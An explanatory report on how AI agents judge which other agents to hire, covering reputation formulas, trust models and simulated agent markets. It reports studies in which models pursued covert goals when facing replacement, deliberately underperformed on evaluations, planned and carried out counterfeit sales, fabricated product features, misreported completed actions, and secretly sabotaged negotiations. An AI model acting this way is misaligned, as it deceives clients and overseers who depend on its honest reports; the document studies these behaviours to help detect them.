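# How AI agents can judge which other agents to hire: outcome, interaction, network, capability and alignment signals compared

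## The delegation decision and the five kinds of signal

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by looking things up, running software tools, writing files and exchanging messages with people and other programs. It can also pass part of its work to another agent. For instance, an agent closing a company's accounts might hand the foreign-language contracts to one that specialises in legal translation. The agent that chooses another to do its task is the delegator, and the agent that takes on the task, or is a candidate for it, is the subcontractor. Often the delegator has never dealt with any of the candidates and must judge them on whatever evidence it can find.

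*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does what. Under this definition, delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and sets up ways for the parties to trust one another. A bad choice of agent can do harm because the agent receives authority. For example, a translator has to read the contracts, and an agent that pays invoices needs access to the bank account.

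A job requires more trust when the work is hard to check, as with open-ended research, or hard to undo, as with sending an email. The delegator needs less trust in the other agent if it can check code with a good set of automated tests, or throw away a bad draft of an email before it is sent. It also need not hire a stranger. As Tomašev and colleagues point out, it can do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, or go back to an agent it already trusts, and for small routine jobs, negotiating and checking may take more effort than the job is worth.

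### Hidden ability and hidden conduct

The delegator's basic difficulty is that it lacks information the subcontractor has. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses this with a standard model from economics, in which a principal gives work to an agent who knows more and may have different goals. Before hiring, the principal cannot see what type of agent it faces, so a poor candidate can pass for a good one. Economists call this adverse selection. After hiring, the principal cannot see what the agent does, which economists call moral hazard.

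Used cars are the classic case of adverse selection. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one will pay only for average quality, so owners of sound cars withdraw and the average falls. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a goldmine. Hard digging yields $2,000 of gold with probability two thirds and $500 otherwise, while slack digging reverses the odds. The employer sees the gold but not the digging, so a miner on a fixed wage has no reason to dig hard, and the employer expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gives the miner enough reason to dig hard, and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

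The bonus works because the miner wants the money and the gold is easy to count, but neither condition is guaranteed with AI agents. The payment may go to the company that runs the agent without affecting the agent's behavior, and the delegator may not discover errors until long after accepting the work. A bonus also doesn't help the employer choose which miner to hire. Rauba and colleagues recommend better monitoring and feedback tied to outcomes for hidden conduct, and stronger screening for hidden type, including tests that can distinguish superficial alignment from robust alignment.

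They give three reasons why language-model agents in particular are hard to see into. A model works within a context window, the limited text it can take into account at once, and what the subcontractor has read there stays private unless the subcontractor shares it. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and even someone who can read them all cannot easily work out what they compute. And the delegator usually gets an explanation written afterwards, without the reasoning that led to the result. The opaque parameters mostly hide ability, meaning what the agent could do on a new task, whereas the private context and unseen reasoning mostly hide conduct.

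Sources differ on how likely a subcontractor is to exploit any of this. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models pursued covert goals, including simulations in which a model learned that it was about to be replaced. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious. They write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled studies in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations. In open markets, agents also work for different people, so their goals can conflict even without a hidden agenda. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants bidding for the same holiday accommodation on behalf of two users. Each can be faithful to its own user and still be a bad choice to handle the other's business.

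When a job goes wrong, the same opacity makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice. The two call for different responses, so knowing only that the job failed gives a delegator little help in deciding what to do next.

### Reputation and trust

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public record of an agent's past conduct, while trust is specific to one delegator and one task. An agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short of what a particular high-stakes job requires.

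The paper describes trust both as a degree of belief that the subcontractor will do the task as intended and as a threshold that the delegator sets. It is clearer to use "trust" only for the degree of belief. Two delegators can then see the same reputation but trust the subcontractor to different degrees because their tasks differ. Even if their trust is equal, they can decide differently because one has more to lose.

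Trust in this sense can be measured, at least indirectly, because a model should spend less on checking a partner it trusts more. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) gave a model a partner with a controlled history of reliability and the option of paying to check the partner's work. After a failure, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models rechecked broadly, which can let one unreliable component raise the cost of checking across a whole system. The delegator's own habits therefore affect the estimate too, and two delegators can draw different conclusions from the same failure.

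In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) describe reputation as a sanction as well as a source of information. A ride-hailing driver whose rating drops too low loses access to customers, and the prospect of this keeps other drivers careful. Hu et al. doubt that this mechanism carries over to language-model agents. Even if it doesn't, an agent's record might still be useful as information, provided that the agent behind the name has stayed the same.

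Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to implement reputation. The most direct is a tamper-proof ledger that records, for every completed job, whether it succeeded, how much time and computing it used, whether it met its deadline and constraints, and how good the delegator judged the result to be. An agent can game this ledger by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Entries can also be false when they are written, because tamper-proofing only prevents later changes. The paper lists false reports of failure, filed to drive out a competitor, among the threats to the system.

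A web of trust replaces the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a particular skill. A delegator with legal documents to translate could look for agents that hold a legal translation credential from a respected consortium. These credentials handle the problem of easy jobs better than a success rate alone, but the delegator has to judge the issuers.

The remaining approach scores how an agent works. A transparency score reflects how clear and sound its explanations are, and a safety score reflects whether it kept to the prescribed protocols. This could catch an agent that gets good results by unacceptable means. But the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what drives its output, as the same paper notes, so a tidy explanation may raise the transparency score more than it should. With any of the three approaches, the paper proposes letting agents with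 high reputations work under fewer restrictions, which it calls graduated authority.

### Competence and willingness

The distinction between being able and being willing is older than language models. In *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification*, written for researchers on multi-agent systems (MAS), Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) treated trust as the mental background of delegation and as a bet. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argued against economists and sociologists who equated trust with the probability that the other party will perform. They said that two of the main sources of that probability are a belief that the other party can do the task and a belief that it will.

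They express the degree of trust as a product:

trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Opportunity covers the outside conditions, and willingness is itself the product of intending to do the task and persisting in it. Each factor represents how strongly the delegator holds that belief. If conditions are perfect, opportunity is 1, and a subcontractor with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.6 scores 0.54, as does one with ability 0.6 and willingness 0.9. The delegator could give the less able subcontractor an easier task or better tools. Those changes wouldn't help with the less willing one, for which closer supervision or narrower access to data makes more sense.

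The formula assumes that the factors are independent, which seems doubtful for AI agents, since a more capable agent may also be better at concealing what it does. It also leaves out the size of the loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone handle this separately by setting a limit on acceptable damage. If the possible loss is too large, a delegator may refuse to delegate, however likely success is and however much the delegator could gain. Their model describes both sides as having intentions and beliefs, but it can be applied to software whether or not language models have them. "Willing" can simply mean that the agent does what the delegator wants when it is able to, even when it would benefit more from doing something else.

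*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates competence from alignment, using decision theory. In one example, a principal has to choose between two options without knowing which of two equally likely states holds. The right option has a utility of 1 and the wrong one −1, so her expected utility from choosing on her own is 0. An agent that shares her values and puts at least 80% probability on the true state will always choose correctly, which raises her expected utility to 1 if she delegates. An agent with the same beliefs but opposite preferences is just as competent, but it uses those accurate beliefs to choose the wrong option in both states, so delegating to it gives her a utility of −1.

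People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the value of the advice outweighs the harm from the conflict of interest. Herrmann and colleagues prove that an agent must be almost perfectly aligned with the principal to be trusted with whatever decision might arise, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even when their values differ noticeably. The proofs assume ideally rational parties, and Herrmann and colleagues concede that neural networks rarely meet this standard. In practice, it still seems right for a delegator to estimate competence and goal compatibility separately, and to do so for the task at hand.

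### Five signals

The evidence for those estimates falls into five groups, each of which bears on a different question about the subcontractor.

- Outcome signals come from the checked results of finished tasks. Did its earlier work turn out right?
- Interaction signals come from how an agent behaves while working with others. Does it keep agreements and pass on what its partners need to know?
- Network signals are ratings, endorsements and links from other agents. Who vouches for it, and are they credible?
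- Capability signals come from tests or certificates. Can it do this kind of task?
- Alignment signals are evidence about what an agent is trying to achieve. Are its goals compatible with the delegator's?

These five categories organize the evidence, but no single source proposes them as a theory. Other sources divide the evidence differently. Hu and colleagues mention track records, endorsements, verification of the underlying model, and certification. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a trust protocol, cites six categories from Hu and Rong: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Some of these are safeguards more than evidence, since a financial stake changes what an agent stands to lose and a constraint limits what it can do. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) also has five dimensions, but sorts them by where a network can fail, from admitting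 agents to settling payments. It recommends reporting a profile instead of a single score, for much the same reason that Castelfranchi and Falcone resisted a single probability.

The groups overlap slightly. A five-star rating for a finished job describes an outcome, but it is a network signal if the delegator cannot inspect the result and must rely on the rater's word. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the ERC-8004 standard for public agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, notes that earlier research treats feedback as meaningful only when its context is known and the reviewer is credible.

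The five kinds of signal also differ in how directly they reveal an agent's hidden qualities. A test gives evidence about ability, and an interaction mostly about conduct. An outcome combines the two, because the agent had to be both able and willing to succeed. Goals are the hardest to judge, because the delegator has to infer them from behaviour, and good behaviour is weak evidence about goals if the agent had nothing to gain by cheating.

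### Three candidates for one job

Suppose a delegator needs an agent to check that each charge on its supplier invoices matches the terms in its contracts. The task is hard, and correct work is worth 100 to the delegator. The job also requires access to confidential data, which a subcontractor with incompatible goals would misuse, causing the delegator a loss of 500. Three candidates, A, B and C, are available. A dash in the table means that the delegator has no evidence of that kind.

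| Evidence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished jobs | 48 of 50 succeeded | 9 of 10 succeeded | – |
| Easy jobs | 45 of 45 | – | – |
| Hard jobs | 3 of 5 | 9 of 10 | – |
| Trial in which cheating would have paid | – | honest, in one trial | – |
| Endorsements from other agents | – | – | 200 |
| Independent test | – | – | 95% |

The delegator needs to estimate how likely each candidate is to get a hard reconciliation right and how likely it is to have goals that would lead it to misuse the data. The loss from one misuse equals the value of five correct jobs. Only B has been in a situation where it could have gained from dishonesty, and that happened once.

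## Outcome records in simulated markets of AI agents

A record of finished jobs seems the most direct evidence about a subcontractor, because it shows how its work turned out for others who relied on it. It is hard to tell how well such records reflect ability in a real market, where nobody knows how good the workers are. In a simulated market, the experimenter controls each worker's skill and sees every bid. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built such a market, AI-Work, where language-model agents compete for jobs much as freelancers do on Upwork or Fiverr.

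### How agents win work in AI-Work

A standard market runs for 100 rounds and has four types of task, with four jobs of each type. Each job has an 80% chance of appearing in a given round, with a budget of around $4, $6, $8 or $10. An agent spends each round either bidding or training. If it bids, it lists up to five jobs in order of preference with a price for each, and can win at most three. If it trains, it gives up that round's income to raise its skill at one type of task. Agents can see who won recent jobs and what reputation the winners had, but they can't see their rivals' prices or anyone's true skill, including their own.

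The platform chooses on the clients' behalf by giving every bid a score:

score = reputation^0.6 × (price ÷ budget)^−0.4

Each agent has a separate reputation, from 0 to 1, for each type of task. Under this formula, an agent with a better reputation can charge more and still compete. If an agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids 90% of the budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid about 58% to match its score. The platform adds a little random noise to represent clients' individual tastes, then assigns jobs based on both its own ranking and the agents' preferences. The winner receives its full asking price however well it does the job, so good work raises its income only by helping it get hired later.

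In the main experiments, the agents don't carry out the jobs. Each agent has a hidden skill level that starts at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each training round closes a tenth of the gap between that level and 1, so the first round raises it to 0.46. When an agent wins a job, the program takes the agent's skill level, varies it by about 5%, and records the result as the quality of the work. An agent can therefore be unskilled, but it can't slack or cheat on a job it has won. The market has adverse selection without moral hazard, which makes outcomes a much more reliable measure of ability than they would be for most delegators.

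### Turning a record into a probability

A raw success rate is a poor estimate when the record is short, because an agent with one success in one job scores 100%. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed beta reputation in 2002 as a better estimate, and AI-Work uses a version of it.

Let p be the unknown probability that an agent succeeds at a job. Before looking at the record, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the jobs are independent and equally hard, the probability of a particular sequence with S successes and F failures is p^S (1−p)^F. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of p after seeing the record is proportional to that expression, which has the shape of a beta distribution. The estimate is the mean of this distribution:

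estimate = ∫ p^(S+1) (1−p)^F dp ÷ ∫ p^S (1−p)^F dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The lower one equals S! F! ÷ (S+F+1)!, and the upper one has the same form with S+1 in place of S. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

estimate = (S + 1) ÷ (S + F + 2) = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Each agent's score is calculated as if the agent had begun with one success and one failure. An agent with no record scores 1/2, and one with a single successful job scores 2/3. The two imaginary jobs affect the score less as real ones accumulate.

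This formula gives an old job as much weight as a new one, which is a problem if the agent has since trained or its operator has replaced the underlying model. Discounting deals with this by shrinking the existing totals before adding each new result. In AI-Work a job can also count as a partial success, so a job of quality y adds y to the successes and 1 − y to the failures:

new S = λS + y

new F = λF + (1 − y)

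reputation = (S + W·a) ÷ (S + F + W)

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1, a is the starting guess, and W is how many jobs the starting guess counts as. Setting λ = 1, W = 2 and a = 1/2 gives the simpler formula. AI-Work sets W to 1 and sets a to a community base rate, which is the average quality of the last five results by any agents on that type of task.

With the default forgetting factor of 0.5, each new result halves the weight of everything before it, so even a long record never weighs more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 jobs. In a market with a base rate of 0.9, an agent with a long record of perfect work has a reputation of (2 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.97, and a single complete failure would cut it to (1 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.63. With a factor of 0.85, which Chiu and colleagues also tried, the limit is about 6.7 jobs. Faster forgetting follows real changes in skill more closely, but it also makes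 the score depend heavily on the last job or two.

### What reputation did to hiring, prices and newcomers

Chiu and colleagues ran ten markets in which eight language models competed with two programs that followed fixed rules. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took 15.0% of all earnings and its GPT-5 took 14.2%. Greedy, one of the fixed-rule programs, always bid 80% of the budget on the best-paid jobs and took 5.2%.

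An agent's average reputation across the four types of task was a poor predictor of how much work it won. Greedy averaged 3.33 stars out of 5, close to the highest in the market, while GPT-5 averaged 2.80. Specialisation probably explains much of this, because clients look only at an agent's reputation for the type of task they are hiring for. GPT-5's best reputation for any one type was 4.4 stars, against 3.9 for Greedy. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which earned even less than Greedy, also had a best reputation of 3.9, and every other agent reached at least 4.4. Price mattered too, as GPT-OSS-120B won 93% of the time with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget.

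An AI agent with a lead in reputation can win more jobs and extend that lead, because it can take on many jobs at once and a human freelancer cannot. Chiu and colleagues measured market concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one agent earns everything. Among 100 agents acting at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with a single type of task and 0.24 with 64 types, since separate reputations let different agents lead in different types of task. The effect was smaller with 64 language-model agents, where moving from four types of task to sixteen lowered the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.57.

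Agents also asked for more money when clients cared more about reputation. In markets of four, agents prompted to think about their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans asked for 93% of the budget in the closing rounds when reputation made up 90% of the score, and 62% when price did. Agents with a more basic prompt asked for 91% and 67%, respectively.

Reputation alone doesn't seem to have been a strong incentive to do good work. When Chiu and colleagues tied payment to the quality of each job, average client utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66. Some of that gain may have come from clients paying less for poor work, since the share of rounds that agents spent training rose only from 19% to 24%.

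An agent with no results starts with the community base rate as its reputation. This helps it get a first job, but it can also put it ahead of agents with real records. If the last five results in the community average 0.8, a newcomer starts at 0.8, while an established agent whose work always scores 0.7 has a reputation of (1.4 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.73. The established agent would do better to drop its name and rejoin under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Chiu and colleagues did not test how newcomers fare, because no agents joined part-way through a run. This matters for the agent job sites that appeared in early 2026, such as ClawGig and Clawlancer, which they describe as having cheap entry and limited verification.

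AI-Work also makes it easier for an agent to recover its reputation than a pure outcome record would. Whenever an agent trains, the platform tests it and adds the result to its reputation. An agent that bids and wins nothing also gets some training and a test, so it can rebuild its score without being hired. The star rating therefore mixes outcome and capability signals. Since every market had a reputation system, the experiments cannot show how much worse clients would have done without one.

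### Easy work and the choice between A and B

The simple beta formula gives these estimates for the three candidates to reconcile the invoices:

| Record used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished jobs | 49/52 = 0.94 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Hard jobs only | 4/7 = 0.57 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

A looks clearly better than B on the pooled record, but B does better on hard jobs. The delegator has a hard job to fill, so the lower row is the relevant one. Correct work is worth 100, so choosing A over B would lower the delegator's expected value by about 26, before considering what either might do with the confidential data. Five hard jobs are not many, and A may just have been unlucky. But if every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 90% chance that B is better at hard jobs.

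A's pooled record looks good because nine tenths of its jobs were easy. It succeeded at all of those and at 60% of the hard ones (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%). Another 50 easy successes would make the pooled estimate more misleading, raising it to 0.97 without giving the delegator any more information about hard jobs. This happens because the beta formula treats all jobs as equally hard.

Because agents can usually choose their work, outcome records in general can favor agents that take easier jobs. This can happen without the deliberate gaming that Tomašev and colleagues warned about, since clients may send a cheap agent mostly easy jobs. The main AI-Work runs cannot show the problem, because every job of a given type is equally hard. Keeping a separate reputation for each type would stop an agent from using its success in translation to win accounting work, but not from picking the easiest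 accounting jobs.

The obvious remedy is to count easy and hard jobs separately, as in the lower row of the table, but this shrinks the sample for A from 50 observations to five. Somebody also has to decide which jobs are hard, and a subcontractor that labels its own work has a reason to exaggerate. The failure rate of other agents on similar jobs would be a better measure of difficulty, if enough of them have tried. It would also help to record the jobs an agent turned down, which a list of finished work leaves out.

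Discounting older outcomes can make easy work even more useful to an agent that wants to hide a failure. Suppose the delegator still starts from one success and one failure but uses AI-Work's forgetting factor of 0.5. A long perfect record then gives an estimate of only 0.75. One failure lowers it to 0.50, and three easy successes bring it back to 0.72.

The same rule could also hurt B. Its estimate would be 0.75 if its one failure was the first of its ten jobs, but only 0.50 if the failure was the most recent, the same as for C, which has no record. A forgetting factor of 0.9 narrows the range to between 0.77 and 0.84, which seems more sensible unless the delegator has reason to think that B has changed.

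### Sellers that plan around their ratings

An agent that chooses easy work may still do every job honestly. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents would exploit a reputation system by being dishonest. They ran five simulations of an online shop, each lasting ten rounds, with ten sellers and ten buyers all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

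A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could advertise a low-quality product as high-quality, for a profit of $6 instead of the $4 from an honest high-quality sale. The buyer then paid $8 for something worth $4. Buyers learned the true quality after buying and gave a thumbs up or down, which appeared in the seller's public totals after a delay.

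Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about their intentions. They were looking for plans to exploit five known weaknesses of reputation systems:

| Weakness | What the seller would do | Rate of stated intent |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Cheat near the end, when bad ratings no longer matter | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drop a bad record and return under a new identity | 63% |
| Initial window | Cheat at the start, while buyers have no ratings to go on | 43% |
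| Value imbalance | Earn good ratings on cheap sales, then cheat on expensive ones | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Cheat while recent bad ratings have yet to appear | 16% |

Value imbalance is the closest of these to A's record. A seller could deliver high-quality goods that it had advertised as low-quality, losing $1 on each to build up good ratings. Such a seller can do well on the expensive sale but chooses not to, whereas A may be bad at hard jobs. A pooled record hides both problems, and counting outcomes separately by difficulty or value would help with both.

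The sellers' actions were much milder than their stated plans. With only ratings as protection, about 46 of the 357 sales in an average run (13%) were counterfeit. This is surprisingly low, because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the seller's ratings. Lei and colleagues calculate that a purely profit-seeking seller would have cheated on every item from the first round, making $54 a round instead of $16 from honest high-quality sales. Something other than the risk of losing sales must have limited GPT-4o's cheating, perhaps its training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ratings restrain sellers who could lose customers, or about agents with other goals, since each seller was prompted to pursue only maximum profit.

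In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating on a warranted product earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds one quarter. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales, or 3%, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from 776 to 1,485. A deposit can still deter cheating in the final round, when a seller no longer needs its reputation, but only if the buyer can prove the claim was false.

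### When the platform sees only complaints

Chiu and colleagues expect that reputation would be redundant if checking work were free and perfect. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the platform never learns the true outcome and can rely only on customer complaints.

The sellers were language models that wrote product listings based on real brand catalogues. Each market had 30 sellers and lasted five or six rounds, and the researchers ran 30 markets with each of four models. A seller saw only some of a product's true features, and listing a feature the product did not have counted as a fabrication. In a preliminary test, the models had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure, even when instructed to list only genuine features.

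Complaints are an imperfect guide to this. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the simulation assumes that buyers scrutinise highly rated sellers less, so they miss more of their lies. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty to correct for both:

loss of reputation = c × (1 + k × reputation) × max(0, complaint rate − tolerated rate)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty and k sets how much it grows with reputation. In their market, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained, the tolerated rate was 7.5%, and k was about 3.6. So a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. Above the tolerated rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses about 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation near zero and the same complaint rate.

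Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule and 96% under beta reputation, which counts every mistaken complaint as a failure. They kept 91% under a simple penalty proportional to complaints. The rule protected all of their sales because its tolerated rate was set above the rate of mistaken complaints, which a real platform would have to estimate. Yang and colleagues suggest using the sellers with the fewest complaints as a guide, but this works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

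Mistaken complaints could also have affected B's record. If the record came from unchecked client reports, and clients wrongly reported 5% of good jobs as failures, an agent that did all ten jobs correctly would still have a 40% chance of showing at least one failure.

The penalty reduced the sales of dishonest sellers, but on its own it barely changed how much they fabricated. Fabrication fell when the software also added a note to a seller's prompt after its reputation dropped. The note attributed the drop to whatever the seller had changed in its last listing and told it to reverse the change. In a version that kept reminding the seller afterwards, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note of similar length, given at the same moments, had almost no effect.

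Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the sellers held back only when lying lost them sales. But the note also told them what to do, so they may have been partly following an instruction. Either way, a delegator shouldn't assume that the prospect of a bad record will keep a subcontractor honest. This supports Hu and colleagues' doubt about reputation as a sanction, at least for agents that don't connect lost business with their own conduct.

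The method's penalty also works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones, which they might not do when they can't judge a service's quality even after delivery. A seller that fabricated just enough to stay within the tolerated rate would mislead about 2% of buyers in the standard market, and 12.5% if mistaken complaints rose to 20%.

### How far a few runs and models can be generalised

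With only five runs, chance has a large effect on the averages. In the market that Lei and colleagues ran with ratings alone, counterfeit sales averaged 45.8 per run, with a standard deviation of 21.5. The usual small-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 72 for that mean. Warrants probably reduced counterfeiting, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 58 sales per run. In AI-Work, GPT-OSS-120B's share of earnings was 15.0% ± 3.9 and GPT-5's was 14.2% ± 5.8, which is very weak evidence that GPT-OSS-120B earns more.

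Chiu and colleagues tested how agents behaved when they could see the winning prices from earlier rounds, using ten versions of their market with different rules and five runs for each condition. Seeing past prices lowered winning bids in the closing rounds in all ten versions, from an average of 71% of the budget to 61%. In the main experiment, agents who saw past prices also trained less, but this happened in only five of the ten versions. The price effect therefore looks like a consequence of the basic market design, while the training effect depends on the specific rules.

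Repeating a simulation with the same model can't show whether other models would behave the same way. Ten GPT-4o sellers are ten copies of one model, so their unanimous plan to cheat at the end could be specific to GPT-4o. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested responded very differently to the same note. Newer models have since replaced all the models used in the three studies.

These simulations are therefore more useful for showing how a record can mislead than for measuring how often it will. Lei and colleagues also ran markets in which sellers could exchange messages and received news of financial trouble, which the researchers expected to encourage cheating. With ratings alone, counterfeit sales averaged between 7 and 10 per run in these markets, compared with 46 in the original market. This difference was larger than the effect of introducing warrants, but the design doesn't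 show whether the messages or the news caused it.

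## Behaviour during collaboration in repeated negotiations and group tasks

An outcome record shows what an agent delivered but not how it worked. A delegator can also judge a subcontractor's conduct by working alongside it or reading a log of its messages and actions. These interaction signals are available before the job is finished.

### What a correct result can hide

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for misconduct behind the successes that a benchmark reports. They ran three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, on a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and checked six things:

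- Did the agent follow the company's rules?
- Did it describe those rules correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated preferences?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one check. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts was between 18% and 58% on the original scoring, and between 2% and 24% once Cao and colleagues excluded successes with violations. The exact figures depend on GPT-5's judgement, and GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. Still, a client who looked only at whether the booking had changed would miss most of these violations.

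The invoice job has the same problem. Suppose one of the contracts is missing. One agent asks for it, while another assumes that last year's terms still apply. If the terms haven't changed, both get the right answer and both are recorded as successes. B's nine successes could include such lucky guesses.

Failures can also differ in ways a record leaves out. A failed two of its five hard jobs. If it told the clients it was unsure of those results, they could have checked them before paying anyone, but if it reported that everything matched, they probably found out much later. The record would show two failures either way, but an agent that admits its errors is much safer to hire.

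Interaction evidence still needs careful interpretation. Cao and colleagues count the customer's messages to measure how much effort the agent demands. If an agent asked for a missing contract, the customer's reply would add to that count, so a delegator that valued only short conversations would favour an agent that guessed instead of asking.

### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can turn their observations of each other into useful trust scores. In its game, five agents represent organisations negotiating a project, such as a permit scheme for neighbourhood freight hubs. They have to settle five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. Each agent has its own private points for every option, up to a total of 100. If the negotiation fails, each honest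 agent gets a fixed payoff, which is between 60 and 70 points in the main version, so it should refuse any deal worth less.

The agents take turns proposing a complete deal and explaining it publicly. The other four then vote at the same time and give their reasons. A deal passes if four of the five agents support it, counting the proposer. The game ends if no deal passes within 15 rounds.

Two of the four honest agents are hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than the minimum, and two are pragmatic. The fifth agent has secret instructions to prevent any deal while appearing to negotiate normally. Every game has eight to ten deals that would satisfy all four honest agents, and they could pass any of these without the saboteur's vote. A second version has one hard bargainer, three pragmatic agents and different payoffs.

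The same five agents played 20 different games in a row, and the researchers repeated this series ten times for each condition. The agents did not see transcripts of earlier games when they negotiated. They carried forward only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Each agent saw only its own scores, so the honest agents couldn't compare their suspicions, and the saboteur couldn't see how much the others distrusted it.

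After each game, the agents read the full public transcript and updated their scores. Sarker and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Beta reputation.** The agent counts each party's positive and negative acts, and a program calculates the score. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is positive. Raising a new objection without explanation after the others have dealt with the old one is negative, as is breaking a commitment. Rejecting deals does not count as negative by itself.
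- **Rubric.** The agent works out five measures of obstruction, such as how often a party helped to block a deal that failed by one vote, how little support its own proposals attracted, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The agent chooses how to weight the five.
- **Free-form judgement.** The agent chooses its own criteria and gives each party a score for the game.

The beta method uses the formula from the simulated markets, with each game counting as one job however many acts the agent noticed. Three positive acts and one negative act add 0.75 to the successes and 0.25 to the failures, which raises a new partner from 0.50 to 1.75 ÷ 3 = 0.58. Earlier games lose 10% of their weight after each new one. The other two methods use a moving average:

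new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × score for the latest game

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The other models tested either reached a deal in nearly every game anyway or often accepted deals worse for them than no deal, so their results showed little about the value of trust.

Both models were good at identifying the saboteur. An agent that ranked the others at random would put the saboteur last a quarter of the time. With free-form judgement, Gemini put it last in 98% of its assessments and Grok in 75–89%. With the rubric, Gemini did so in 74–77% and Grok in 95–97%. With Beta reputation, the figure was between 89% and 96% for both models. Beta reputation looks like the safest choice for a delegator that doesn't know how well its own model judges other agents, perhaps because the model only has to report events and the program does the arithmetic.

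### Why accurate trust did not produce deals

Giving the agents accurate scores didn't significantly increase how often they reached a deal. The scores helped only when the researchers also explained how to use them. They told the agents to doubt the motives behind a distrusted party's proposals, to accept a tolerable deal when trusted parties supported it, and to stop seeking votes they would never get.

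To separate the effect of the advice from that of better scores, Sarker and colleagues replayed some of the games. Grok received the same trust scores it had formed without advice, but this time with the advice added. These were its agreement rates in the version with one hard bargainer:

| Method | Scores only | Same scores with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% |
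| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the agreement rate that agents achieve and the best rate the same model could achieve with the same scores. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the improvement in each row is a lower bound on the gap.

The benefit over having no trust scores is smaller, because Grok reached a deal in 45.5% of games without them. With advice and random scores, it reached a deal in 55.5%. That increase could be due to chance, but the advice may have helped a little by discouraging agents from holding out. In the version with two hard bargainers, the replay raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could also be due to chance. Gemini gained less than Grok despite having the most accurate scores.

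In about 90% of the failed games between Gemini agents with trust scores, a deal that suited every honest agent failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected it. The hard bargainer usually knew which party was the saboteur but almost never realised that this made its own vote decisive.

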